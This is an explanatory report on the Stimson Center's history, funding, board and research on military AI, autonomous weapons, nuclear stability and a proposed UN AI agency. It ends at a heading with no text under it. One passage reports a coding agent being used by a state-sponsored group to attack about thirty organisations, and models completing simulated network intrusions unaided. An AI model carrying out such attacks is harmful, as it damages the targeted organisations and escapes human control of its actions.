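# The Stimson Center's leadership and its work on AI, military autonomy and global governance

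## The centre's founders, presidents and board, 1989 to 2026

The Stimson Center is a nonpartisan foreign policy think tank in Washington. Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon, both arms control specialists, founded it in 1989. Its researchers now work on subjects as varied as North Korea, unregulated mining in Southeast Asia and artificial intelligence (AI). Brian Finlay, its president for more than ten years, died on 3 June 2026. Rachel Stohl, until then the head of its research programmes, became acting president.

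A think tank researches policy and tries to influence governments, which are free to ignore its advice. According to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a January 2025 study of how American think tanks are funded, their scholars advise Congress and the executive branch on bills, write questions for hearings, testify at those hearings and help draft laws. They also often appear in the press.

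Stimson divides its research into programmes, each run by a programme director who is usually also a senior fellow. A few programme heads have the title "program lead" or "project lead" instead. Programmes also receive their own funding, and the Stimson Center's *2022 Donors and Funders* (2024) lists each gift under the programme it supports or as "General Support".

Analysts, research associates and assistants rank below the directors. The centre has many nonresident fellows, outside experts who are affiliated with it but are not on its full-time staff. They made up 41 of the 70 people under "Research Team" on the Stimson Center's staff list of April 2026, so a Stimson paper may well be by someone who doesn't work there full time. According to the Stimson Center's *2025 in Focus* (2025), the most-read publication in the centre's history is by a nonresident fellow, Christopher Clary, and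 covers the India–Pakistan crisis of May 2025. The centre also has distinguished fellows and senior advisers, including former ambassadors and former Stimson staff.

The April list had no programme devoted to AI. Work on AI is spread across Cindy Vestergaard's Converging Technology and Global Security Program, Allison Pytlak's Cyber Program, Richard Ponzio's programme on global governance, and Julian Mueller-Kaler's Strategic Foresight Hub, which runs a fellowship on responsible AI. By October 2026 the centre's website menu listed AI as an "emerging issue", next to critical minerals.

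### The founders and the first presidents

Blechman had been assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Carter, and from 1984 he ran a research consultancy, DFI International. He chaired Stimson's board from 1989 to 2007, according to the centre, and rejoined the board in 2014. Krepon, who had worked in the executive branch and on Capitol Hill, was the centre's first president and served until 2000.

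The two founders later wrote that the world was changing so fast in 1989 that "familiar policy prescriptions were increasingly irrelevant". They named the centre after Henry L. Stimson (1867–1950), a lawyer and statesman, because he stood for international engagement and for working with both parties. On the centre's history page, they described their aim as "pragmatic steps toward ideal objectives".

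In Krepon's years the centre worked mainly on nuclear and chemical weapons. It campaigned for the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. It also promoted the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets countries inspect each other's territory from the air. Blechman steered a task force on whether the United States should seek to eliminate nuclear weapons. Its members included General Andrew Goodpaster and the arms negotiator Paul Nitze. Krepon spent much of his time trying to bring Cold War practices of notification and restraint to India and Pakistan, which were new nuclear rivals.

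The Stimson Center's *Remembering Michael Krepon*, a tribute after his death in July 2022, credits him and Blechman with "essential roles" in Open Skies, the Nonproliferation Treaty's extension and the ratification of the chemical weapons treaty. This is an institution's praise for its founder, and it is hard to test because governments negotiated all three and many other groups lobbied for them. The centre's influence also had limits, since the US Senate voted down the test ban treaty in 1999 despite the centre's support.

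Krepon was president until 2000, according to his biography, and Ellen Laipson arrived in 2002. It is unclear who led the centre in between.

Laipson came from federal service, according to the *Stimson Center* entry in LittleSis, a database of influential people and organisations. She stayed for more than 13 years, and the centre's agenda widened in that time. Victoria Holt ran a programme on UN peace operations until 2009, and Finlay built one called Managing Across Boundaries, which treated drug smuggling, the arms trade, human trafficking and weapons of mass destruction as linked problems. The MacArthur Foundation gave the centre an award for creative and effective institutions.

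The centre's finances weakened in the years before Finlay took over. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Henry L Stimson Center*, which go back to 2011, show that revenue fell from $7.0 million in 2012 to $4.9 million in 2013, when the centre lost $1.1 million. Smaller losses followed in 2014 and 2015. Net assets (what the centre owned minus what it owed) fell by almost half in three years, from $3.4 million to $1.8 million.

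### Brian Finlay, 2015 to 2026

Finlay, a Canadian, had worked for his country's public health agency and foreign ministry before he emigrated. In the United States he was a researcher at the Brookings Institution and a program officer at the Century Foundation, and he ran a lobbying initiative on counterterrorism. At Stimson he co-developed the Cooperative Nonproliferation Program, which worked with two administrations and dozens of private companies on the weapons of mass destruction that the Soviet Union left behind. He became vice president in 2014. As president he contributed to the centre's 2019 report on military AI.

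Brian Finlay became president on 1 October 2015. The Stimson Center's announcement that year gives the date, and its tax filing for 2015 lists both him and Laipson as president. The heading of the centre's biography of him, *Brian Finlay*, wrongly gives 2016, though the text under it gives 2015.

The centre's regional work grew under him, and in 2025 alone it launched or rebuilt programmes on Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa, Japan and Korea. By its own count it put out more than 486 publications that year and held 84 public events. The centre credits him with having "transformed its business model". Its tax filings do show a shift from paid work, listed as "program services", towards contributions. In 2015 paid work brought in 59 per cent of revenue and contributions 37 per cent, and by 2024 contributions brought in 78 per cent. But reported income from paid work was close to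 zero from 2017 to 2020 and then $5.1 million in 2021, which looks at least partly like a change in how accountants classified the same kind of income.

The larger claim is about size. Under Finlay the centre "quadrupled", according to the Stimson Center's *Stimson Remembers the Life and Legacy of President and CEO Brian Finlay* (2026), the notice of his death. The filings allow a check, at least up to 2024:

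| Measure (ProPublica) | 2015 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.68 million | $14.86 million | 3.2 times |
| Spending | $4.86 million | $13.74 million | 2.8 times |
| Salaries and wages, executives excluded | $1.60 million | $5.32 million | 3.3 times |
| Total assets | $3.35 million | $15.03 million | 4.5 times |
| Net assets | $1.82 million | $7.67 million | 4.2 times |

The centre roughly tripled in size. Only its assets quadrupled, and assets are an odd way to measure a research organisation. Starting from 2015 also makes the growth look larger, because revenue that year was the lowest of any year from 2011 to 2024. From 2014, Laipson's last full year, revenue grew 2.6 times and spending 2.2 times. None of these figures is adjusted for inflation.

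The claim could still be true if "size" means headcount, for which the filings give no series, or if 2025 was a very good year, with revenue of about $18.7 million. In July 2026, the latest accounts on the Stimson Center's *Funding & Finances* page were those for 2024. The centre has overestimated its growth before. When it promoted Stohl and Holt to vice president, it forecast that its staff and budget in 2020 would be triple those of 2016, but spending in 2020 was just under double the 2016 level.

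Spending rose mostly steadily and is a better guide to the centre's growth than revenue. Stimson books a multi-year grant in the year the donor commits to it, so revenue jumps and then falls. The centre had a surplus of $3.4 million in 2018, then lost a total of $3.7 million over the next two years.

### The succession of 2026

Finlay died of gallbladder cancer at 53. The notice that day named Rachel Stohl as acting president and chief executive.

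Stohl had joined the centre in 2011 and led its Conventional Defense program. She specialises in the international arms trade, including drones, small arms and the use of children in armed conflict, and had consulted for the United Nations. Under Finlay she became a vice president and then senior vice president in charge of all the research programmes, so she already supervised the programme directors when she received the acting appointment.

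No permanent appointment had followed by mid-November. The notice of 3 June is the latest to name anyone in the post. The Stimson Center's home page of 15 November 2026 still had a tribute to Finlay and no mention of a successor. It also had a press release headed "Remembering Mathew Burrows". Burrows had appeared on the April list as the centre's counselor and a program lead.

### The board

The board of directors chooses the centre's permanent president, as it did in 2015, and sets the centre's rules on money. Board members are unpaid and don't write the research.

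Blechman's successors as chair have come from government, the armed forces and contracting. Lincoln Bloomfield Jr., who had held posts at the Defense Department, the State Department and the White House, is listed as chair in the filings for 2013 to 2016 and oversaw the handover of the presidency from Laipson to Finlay. David Lane is listed as chair in the filings for 2018 and 2020. Susan Chodakewitz followed and led a year-long search for her successor, Herbert "Hawk" Carlisle, a retired four-star Air Force general. His term began on 1 May 2022, according to the Stimson Center's *Stimson Names Herbert "Hawk" Carlisle Chair of Board of Directors* (2022). He had previously been president of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body for defence companies.

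Chodakewitz returned as chair on 1 January 2024 and still held the post when Finlay died. When appointed, she was chief strategy and growth officer at Cadmus, a consultancy. She had earlier run Nathan Associates, another consultancy with government clients, and been an executive at Tetra Tech and SAIC, a large federal contractor.

In December 2025 the Stimson Center (2025) added four directors, and two of them have strong ties to the defence business:

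- Brett Lambert was vice president of corporate strategy at Northrop Grumman, the arms maker, and now runs the Densmore Group, a national security consultancy. From 2009 to 2013 he was the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy. He had sat on Stimson's board before, from January 2014.
- Raj Shah co-founded Shield Capital, which invests in commercial technology with defence uses, and chairs Resilience, a cybersecurity firm. The name is common. This Shah is the former F-16 pilot who led the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, its outpost to Silicon Valley, and wrote *Unit X* about it.
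- Eliot Kang spent more than two decades at the State Department on nonproliferation, and was acting under secretary for arms control.
- Jill Weise is a managing director at Kroll, a corporate advisory firm, and made her career in international taxation.

Shah's board seat matters most to readers of the centre's work on AI. His firm stands to gain when armed forces buy new technology from start-ups, and Stimson's researchers write about whether and how armed forces should use such technology. *Henry L. Stimson Center*, a profile on the conservative Capital Research Center's website InfluenceWatch, also lists board members with links to Lockheed Martin and Boeing. These ties are roughly what one would expect of a Washington foreign policy board and are not evidence that a director has interfered with a paper, but they are a reason to read the author list and the board list together.

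### Money and the rules on independence

Revenue in 2024, the latest year with accounts, was $14.9 million. According to InfluenceWatch, which has the best breakdown by kind of funder, about 45 per cent of revenue came from foundations, 18 per cent from foreign governments, 17 per cent from the US government and 12 per cent from companies. InfluenceWatch dates these figures to 2023, but they may be from 2022, because its total is within $1,000 of the revenue in the 2022 tax filing and some $300,000 below that in the 2023 filing. The shares probably haven't changed much since, as Impala's *The Henry L Stimson Center*, a summary of tax data, puts government grants at over 35 per cent of revenue in 2024, about the same as the two government shares combined.

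The MacArthur Foundation's *Stimson Center* page lists a grant of $500,000 over two years from 2025. The defence firms General Dynamics and DRS Technologies were on the centre's donor list for 2015. Its corporate partner in AI is Microsoft, whose Office of Responsible AI works with Stimson on the responsible AI fellowship, which was in its third year in 2025.

The Stimson Center's one-page *Funding Policy* (2024) bars the centre from taking money from any funder who "dictates or constrains, explicitly or implicitly" its work or findings. The centre does no classified research and turns down funders who would stop it publishing or control its methods or whom it talks to. It discloses its donors every year, though the board's executive committee can approve anonymous gifts case by case. Management reviews funders over the life of a grant.

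The Quincy Institute has published the most detailed criticism of think tank funding, and its findings on Stimson are mixed. Quincy itself campaigns against what it calls an overly militarised foreign policy. It gave Stimson five stars out of five for openness, one more than it gave itself, because Stimson publishes exact dollar amounts for nearly all its donors. Of the 50 think tanks in the study, 18 disclosed almost nothing.

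Stimson does less well on financial independence. Quincy listed it first among the top recipients of US government money after the RAND Corporation, which works directly for the government. In the March 2026 update of Quincy's *Think Tank Funding Tracker*, Stimson ranked fifth for money from foreign governments, with at least $15.69 million since 2019. That is roughly a fifth of its total revenue from 2019 to 2024, which was about $70 million.

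Quincy argues that donors of such money seldom dictate conclusions, but that researchers guess what the next grant depends on and soften a sentence or avoid a question. Its evidence comes largely from interviews that two scholars, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, conducted with think tank staff and grant managers. One interviewee said a "very disloyal" recipient might not get funded again. Quincy's examples of donors who commissioned or commented on reports concern other institutions, such as the Atlantic Council and the Center for a New American Security. Quincy also says its funding data do not prove causation.

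Finlay had given the centre's general answer years earlier, while he was vice president. After Transparify, a group that rated think tanks on financial openness, awarded Stimson five stars, he argued in a piece for the centre that full disclosure builds trust and strengthens its recommendations, and that Stimson did not serve the purposes of any funder, including the US government. This is a convincing reply to the charge of hidden money, and Quincy's own rating supports it. It only partly answers the charge of self-censorship. The funding policy can stop a donor from dictating a finding, but a researcher who trims a draft with next year's grant in mind has broken no rule, and readers can't identify such drafts from even an exact donor list.

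## Research on military AI, autonomy and emerging technology, 2019 to 2026

Military AI covers any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to choosing targets. It comes up in the work of several Stimson Center programmes that mainly study other subjects. Only one job title on the Center's April 2026 staff list mentions AI, that of Giulia Neaher, research analyst for the Responsible AI Fellowship, which deals with civilian uses.

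### Who leads the work

| Person | Title in April 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Cindy Vestergaard | Project lead, Converging Technology and Global Security Program | New technologies and the control of weapons of mass destruction |
| Allison Pytlak | Senior fellow and director, Cyber Program | Cyberattacks, deterrence and UN cyber talks |
| Julian Mueller-Kaler | Chief of staff; senior fellow and director, Strategic Foresight Hub | AI governance and great power competition |
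| Giulia Neaher | Research analyst, Responsible AI Fellowship | AI policy, especially in developing countries |
| Kelly Grieco | Senior fellow | Air power and drones |
| Elias Yousif | Fellow and deputy director | Arms transfers |

Vestergaard's background is in nuclear safeguards, the checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons. According to the Stimson Center's *Cindy Vestergaard*, she ran the centre's safeguards programme from 2016 to 2022 and its blockchain programme from 2018. In 2023 she was a vice president at the technology company DataTrails. She returned in about March 2024 to head the new programme. The Stimson Center's *Converging Technology and Global Security* describes the programme as testing whether blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, can make safeguards more transparent.

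Neaher works in Mueller-Kaler's hub and, according to the Stimson Center's *Giulia Neaher*, leads its AI policy projects. She was previously assistant director of the Atlantic Council's GeoTech Center.

Yousif often writes with Rachel Stohl, now the acting president. The Stimson Center held an event on armed drones in October 2020, but the pieces by Stohl and Yousif that it was promoting in spring 2025 were about American arms transfer policy and landmines.

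The Stimson Center's home page, which carried the remembrance of Mathew Burrows, named nobody to replace him as a program lead.

### The 2019 workshop

The centre's most direct work on military AI came out of a workshop in August 2019. Stimson organised it with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organisation, and Switzerland funded it. Officials, company staff and academics met for two days at UN headquarters in New York. The organisers also commissioned papers from the American Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, the Russian Vadim Kozyulin and the Chinese author Wu Jinhuai.

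Melanie Sisson, then a nonresident fellow at Stimson, summarised the discussion in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The participants spent much of their time on software that helps commanders make decisions, although most public attention goes to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

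They worried that errors would pass unnoticed when a commander with too much data to read uses an AI system to sort it. Nobody can easily see how the system reached its answer, and people come to trust it instead of checking it. The errors may be accidental, or an enemy may have caused them by corrupting the training data. The commander has less time to catch them if the other side is also using AI to decide faster. Rivalry adds to the problem, they argued, because a military that fears coming second has a reason to field systems before it has finished testing them.

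The participants also saw benefits, including better surveillance, cheaper maintenance and fewer civilian deaths. Their recommendations were modest:

- Governments and companies should agree on common terms and test protocols.
- Private companies should have a place on the committees that review new weapons.
- Governments should be open about new military uses of AI.
- Engineers should learn more about international relations, and officials more about how AI works.

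This is not alarmist, and Sisson wrote that it was important not to be. It is weak evidence, since it records what unnamed people said in a discussion, but it correctly treated the subject as broad when most discussion was about killer robots. Scharre explained why breadth matters in his paper, which also appeared as the Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He expected AI to change war much as industrialisation did, through many uses of a general technology, whereas nuclear weapons were one invention that governments could single out.

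### AI and nuclear weapons

The same report has what seems to be Stimson's fullest treatment of AI and strategic stability, a four-page piece by Jennifer Spindel, who was at the University of New Hampshire. Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race to build more weapons.

Spindel drew together the three commissioned papers. Their authors agreed that AI should probably not make launch decisions but could improve early warning. A nuclear missile can arrive in as little as eight minutes, so a system that identified an attack or a false alarm sooner would give leaders more time to think.

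AI systems are hard to train for nuclear war because nobody can rehearse one under real conditions, whereas a self-driving car can practise for millions of miles on public roads. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought five were too few for a real attack and reported a malfunction. An AI system might or might not have made the same judgement. Spindel compared this incident with the record of the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British plane and then an American one within days in 2003 while running in automated mode.

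She also described how AI could make a deliberate first strike more likely. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to hit back after an attack, and submarines usually guarantee this because they are hard to find. Kozyulin suggested that AI might make them easier to find. If a government believed, even mistakenly, that its submarines could be found, it might use its weapons early for fear of losing them. It might also raise its alert level or give commanders advance permission to fire, which would make an accident more likely.

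This is a good account of the problem, and the centre has added little to it. Its 2022 brief on arms control has one sentence on AI in the chain of command causing a war by mistake. Its 2025 memo on converging technologies has one sentence on opaque AI in nuclear weapons systems and a shorter remark about quantum technology. Robert Manning, a distinguished fellow on the April list, covered the wider subject in *Emerging technologies* (2020), but he wrote that for the Atlantic Council.

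### The 2022 arms control brief

Richard Ponzio's programme published the brief *Bolstering Arms Control in a Contested Geopolitical Environment* (Moodie and Zhang, 2022). Michael Moodie had retired after a career that included senior posts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Jerry Zhang was a master's student at Georgetown University and a former Stimson intern.

They argued that arms control was failing just as governments needed it most. They recommended patient engagement between the major powers, especially with China; a larger role for small states, industry and scientists; and less reliance on formal treaties that every country must accept.

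Most of the brief reviews recent history. Its only original data is a count of votes in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in autumn 2021. The committee considered 61 resolutions and voted on 33 of them. The United States and China voted differently on 26 of the 33, which Moodie and Zhang took as a sign of how far apart the two countries were. The gap looks smaller if the 28 resolutions that didn't go to a vote are counted as agreement, because the two countries then agreed on 35 of 61. Russia voted with the United States 15 times and with China 16 times.

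AI is a small part of Moodie and Zhang's brief, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits* presented it as a report on autonomous weapons. The article attributed to the brief the view that such weapons "could exacerbate competition and make conflicts more destructive", but Moodie and Zhang had written this about the failure to regulate them.

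### Would limits on autonomous weapons work?

Moodie and Zhang wanted a multilateral regime for weapons that use new technologies, and used autonomous weapons as their example. They didn't explain how it would reduce the danger, though readers can easily infer it.

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait, and both have defences that fire as soon as their software detects an attack. One system fires on a false detection, and the other detects a real attack and fires back. Ships are sinking before either admiral understands what has happened. Neither government wanted a battle, but each had a reason to install fast defences because the other might.

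If both sides have agreed that a person must approve any attack on a crewed ship, a false detection produces a warning on a screen, and an officer has the chance to judge the warning false, as Petrov did. The agreement also reduces the pressure to deploy untested systems, since the rival has accepted the same delay. The two sides' officials also know one another from the talks, which matters when someone has to telephone the other side and explain a mistake. Moodie and Zhang credited Cold War arms control with creating such relationships.

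Verification is the weak point. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. A photograph of a Patriot launcher would not have revealed whether the system was in its automated mode. A government could also change the software hours after passing an inspection. Showing inspectors the code would expose weaknesses to an enemy and wouldn't prove that every drone was running it. A country that complied might go to war with slower weapons than one that cheated.

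Moodie and Zhang discussed verification for chemical and biological weapons but not for software. Verification has had mixed results in their examples. The chemical industry helped negotiators design checks for the Chemical Weapons Convention that protected commercial secrets, but the Biological Weapons Convention has struggled with verification for most of its existence, and the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001.

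The usual reply is to propose narrower limits. Three years after the workshop, Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, judged a ban on all military AI probably infeasible but thought that limits might work in specific cases. Peczeli (2024) similarly proposed restricting the most destabilising applications but not the development of the technology. In remarks to reporters quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, gave the example of systems that could order a preemptive or retaliatory strike by themselves. He thought that all competitors had an interest in avoiding them.

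That seems right, so part of the recommendation still holds. A government has good reason to keep software from starting a nuclear war even if its rival cheats, because a mistake by its own software could destroy the country. Such a rule can therefore hold even when verification is weak. Battlefield drones are a harder case. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that must wait for approval may be useless when it is most needed. This creates a strong temptation to cheat, and nothing in the brief removes it.

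### Converging technologies and AI-run cyberattacks

Vestergaard's programme has studied verification from the inspector's perspective. Its main publication on AI is *A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard 2025), a policy memo whose co-authors include Mueller-Kaler and Christina McAllister, who directs the centre's work on preventing proliferation. Canada's foreign ministry, where Vestergaard used to work, commissioned the memo for an expert meeting during Canada's G7 presidency. It examines how AI, synthetic biology, quantum technologies and additive manufacturing (which includes 3D printing) affect the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

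Inspectors rely on records such as government declarations, surveillance video and certificates for parts, which AI makes easier to forge. Someone who wants to divert nuclear material could falsify safeguards data or invent test results for a counterfeit component. Vestergaard therefore wants to replace the maxim "trust but verify" with "verify then trust", so that inspectors establish that data are genuine before judging whether a country is complying. One tool she suggests is a distributed ledger, the technology behind blockchain, to record who handled each piece of data and when. This would help against later tampering, but not against a false reading entered at the start.

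The memo's best example is an experiment with MegaSyn, an AI tool for designing drugs. Researchers repurposed it to look for poisons, and in under six hours it identified 40,000 toxic molecules, including nerve agents. Identifying a molecule is only an early step towards making it. Some of the other evidence is weaker. The figures on the growth of digital forgery come from Entrust, which sells identity checks, and the claim that less than 3 per cent of AI research concerns safety comes from an explanatory page by IBM.

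Vestergaard recommended that international organisations update the weapons conventions and agree on vocabulary, that technology companies work with nonproliferation experts on safety testing, that universities teach the risks, and that governments pay for research. These recommendations are broad, with no budget or timetable and no indication of which treaty articles need to change. Her more useful point was that regulators often call for a "human in the loop" without discussing at which step of a decision the human is needed.

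In July 2025 the memo said that agentic AI, meaning systems that set and pursue goals, was perhaps a decade away, although it acknowledged that agents for specific tasks were already in use. That forecast soon looked dated. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack around thirty organisations, with agents doing 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two newer models could complete simulated network intrusions from start to finish without human help. The memo's wording could be defended on a strict reading, because people had still given these systems their goals, but that distinction hardly matters for planning defences.

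A commentary featured on the Stimson Center's home page in 2026 described the link between AI and cyberattacks as long expected and now playing out "in the wild". Pytlak's Cyber Program has also published a paper on cyber deterrence by James Siebens, Pytlak and Kathleen Scoggin, and a piece by Pytlak on the UN Security Council in the age of AI.

### The Responsible AI Fellowship

Mueller-Kaler's hub runs the centre's only project devoted entirely to AI, a fellowship that brings together people from developing countries to discuss how AI affects them and how to respond. Fellows receive a stipend, and the centre publishes summaries of their discussions and videos of their proposals.

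Microsoft is the centre's partner in the fellowship and also funds it. Two Microsoft employees, Hiwot Tesfaye and Max Scott, help to run it, and the Stimson Center's project page says that both also belong to the Alfred E. Loomis Council, one of two councils attached to the centre. Microsoft features the fellows in its own series. The company's involvement therefore goes beyond funding, though none of this shows that it has shaped what the fellows write.

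The publications on the Stimson Center's Responsible AI Fellowship page are mostly studies of one region or institution. A paper on courts finds that AI helps judges manage cases but threatens ethics and public trust. Another describes how Thailand has started to use AI to make government more efficient, despite poor coordination between agencies. Others draw lessons for AI from Central Asia's digital transformation, critique AI in Africa from a feminist perspective, and apply indigenous Indian philosophy to technological progress. A memo by Branka Panic, Narun Popattanachai, Aziz Soltobaev and others looks back at the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and suggests how the next one, in India, could take more account of poorer countries.

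These subjects get little attention in Washington, which is a fair argument for the project. The work has almost no connection with the centre's research on weapons.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN handles autonomous weapons separately from civilian AI, which it assigns to the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue that the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The main talks on weapons take place in Geneva, where a group of governmental experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

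In October 2022, days before Moodie and Zhang's brief came out, 70 countries at the UN called for "appropriate rules and measures" on autonomous weapons. They included the United States, which had opposed a treaty the year before. The countries praised the Geneva group's work but conceded that it lacked concrete outcomes. The group later received a mandate to draft the elements of an agreement in time for the convention's 2026 review conference. In December 2024 the General Assembly, which can act by majority, voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York, but there was still no treaty in late 2026.

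Moodie and Zhang had already warned that consensus allows the "tyranny of a single opponent". They pointed to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which used a majority vote to set up a way to assign blame for chemical attacks. For autonomous weapons, the same approach would mean a vote in the General Assembly. Their other example was the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 countries adopted in 2017 but no country with nuclear weapons supports. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise lack the support of the United States, Russia and China. It could still create a stigma, as the landmine ban did, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

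Some of the effort has moved to direct contact between Washington and Beijing. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from about September 2026, an American and a Chinese author propose steps their governments could take. Sisson, who summarised the 2019 workshop for Stimson, has continued to work on the subject at Brookings. She was among the American participants in a dialogue there with Tsinghua University that produced her paper *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

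In June 2026, none of the 12 latest publications shown on the Stimson Center's *AI Security* page was about autonomous weapons or nuclear stability. Five came from the Korea programme, including one by Michael Barnhart on North Korea's use of AI in its cyber operations, economy and armed forces. Others covered online scams, women's jobs and American democracy.

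## Richard Ponzio's programme and its proposal for a UN AI agency, up to September 2024

Richard Ponzio directs Stimson's Global Governance, Justice and Security Program, which proposes reforms to the UN and other international institutions. In September 2023 he and his colleagues called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, or IA2. They modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear safeguards inspections, but gave it much weaker powers. They said its design should reflect the advice of a UN advisory body, but a year later that body recommended a small office instead.

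### Ponzio and the Albright-Gambari Commission

Ponzio worked in peacebuilding, which aims to prevent wars from starting or resuming, before he turned to AI. According to his Stimson Center biography, he worked for the UN from 1999 to 2009, in Afghanistan, Kosovo, Pakistan, Sierra Leone, the Solomon Islands and New York. He later worked at the US State Department, where he coordinated the New Silk Road initiative, a plan to link Afghanistan's economy to those of its neighbours. He has a doctorate in politics and international relations from Oxford.

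Ponzio's work with Stimson began while he was at another think tank, the Hague Institute for Global Justice. The institute's *Commission on Global Security, Justice & Governance* records that the two organisations convened a commission in 2014 under Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state, and Ibrahim Gambari, a former Nigerian foreign minister. Ponzio directed the commission, whose 14 members published *Confronting the Crisis of Global Governance* in June 2015 after more than twenty consultations around the world.

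The commission wanted the permanent members of the UN Security Council to use their vetoes less, and more countries to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It also proposed turning the UN's Peacebuilding Commission into a stronger Peacebuilding Council. The Stimson Center's *Inaugural Launch of the Commission on Global Security, Justice & Governance* (2015) lists the threats the commission emphasised as mass violence in fragile states, climate change, economic shocks and cyberattacks, and does not include AI among them.

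The commissioners hoped their reforms would be in place by the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, but Ponzio was still calling for a Peacebuilding Council in 2024. His programme often carries a proposal from one UN summit to the next, rewording it to suit the agenda.

### The Innovation Network and the Doha Forum

The programme does much of its work through the Global Governance Innovation Network, which Ponzio co-directs. Stimson founded the network in June 2021 with Leiden University, the Brazilian think tank Plataforma CIPÓ and the Academic Council on the United Nations System (ACUNS), an association of scholars. Institutes from Nigeria, India and Qatar later joined as lead members, and ACUNS's *The Global Governance Innovation Network* reports another 95 partner institutions. The network publishes research on reforming international bodies and holds conferences where academics can present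 their ideas to officials.

The programme's funders and partners vary by project. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, and the governments of Qatar and Switzerland supported the project behind *Global Governance Innovation Report 2023* (Ponzio, Yusuf and colleagues, 2023). The Global Challenges Foundation and Club de Madrid, a group of former heads of government, helped convene a conference in Washington in March 2022.

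The AI agency proposal came out of a separate partnership with the Doha Forum, Qatar's annual foreign policy conference. Stimson and the forum have published a joint report every year since 2019. In 2023 the reports gained a third publisher, the Global Institute for Strategic Research, which belongs to a university of the state-backed Qatar Foundation. Qatar's foreign ministry supported the reports, and the forum's director signed the forewords with Brian Finlay.

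Two of the three publishers are therefore Qatari, which is relevant because Stimson receives substantial funding from foreign governments. Qatar has no obvious interest in the AI agency in particular. It has a clearer interest in the 2024 report's closing chapter, which promotes the World Social Summit that Doha was to host in November 2025.

### How AI entered the programme's work

AI was a small part of the arms control brief that Ponzio's programme published in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2023 Ponzio and colleagues put "unconstrained artificial intelligence" last in a list of five global challenges, in a report mainly about peace, disarmament and humanitarian aid. Three months later, AI and cyber technology were the subject of one of the two main chapters of the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2023*. The chapter's lead author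 was Nudhara Yusuf, who coordinated the Innovation Network.

The idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency was already popular. Three founders of OpenAI had suggested one for "superintelligence" that spring, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had supported the idea in June. Yusuf, Ponzio and their co-authors were developing an existing idea.

They argued that technology companies were setting the rules for AI because governments lacked the money and knowledge to keep up. Competition gave each company a reason to cut corners on safety, and the few governments that did regulate were mostly rich ones. In the 46 least developed countries, only 36 per cent of people were online. They therefore argued that any global system should rest on the principles of safety, sustainability and inclusion. By sustainability they partly meant that the rules must last,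 adapting as the technology changes and surviving rivalry between the United States and China.

The chapter is better on institutions than on AI. It wrongly describes the open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause the training of powerful models for six months, as a moratorium signed by SpaceX, Apple and Stability AI. Individuals associated with those companies signed the letter, and no moratorium followed.

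The agency was the first of three proposals. The second was to use the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology that governments were about to negotiate, to speed up progress on the UN's development goals. The third was a treaty on autonomous weapons. At a minimum it would ban autonomous nuclear weapons, and it would require every autonomous weapon to carry a "digital advocate", software that keeps the weapon within the laws of war even after it loses contact with its operators.

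The digital advocate is an ingenious answer to jamming, but it assumes that engineers can write the laws of war as code. An attack is lawful only if the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the military advantage, and lawyers disagree about how to weigh the two. The authors hoped that governments would share the advocate's code with one another even if they kept the rest secret, but this leaves the usual problem of verification.

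### What the agency would do

The 2023 text gives the agency five functions:

- raise the profile of global efforts to regulate AI, and raise money for them
- offer "thought leadership" on AI agreements in the UN General Assembly and Security Council
- monitor, evaluate and report on the AI industry's safeguards, under an international regulatory framework that did not yet exist
- help countries and regional bodies work together on using AI for development
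- coordinate the many existing initiatives on AI governance and spread good practice

A second body, the Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel, would supply the expertise. It was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its members would include leading scientists, some of whom had warned about AI's risks, and people from the industry. They would write long assessments and answer officials' technical questions quickly. The panel was meant to help regulators, who know much less than the companies they regulate. Giving the industry seats partly defeats that purpose, because companies would help write the advice that the agency used to judge them.

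The authors insisted that poorer countries take a meaningful part in negotiating the framework, and warned against repeating the model of the Security Council, where a few powers control any reform. They did not say whether every UN member would join the agency, who would vote, who would pay, or whether a treaty or a General Assembly resolution would create it. The last omission matters most because the General Assembly can set up a body by resolution, but it would normally take a treaty to oblige countries to open their laboratories to one.

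### Would it inspect and enforce?

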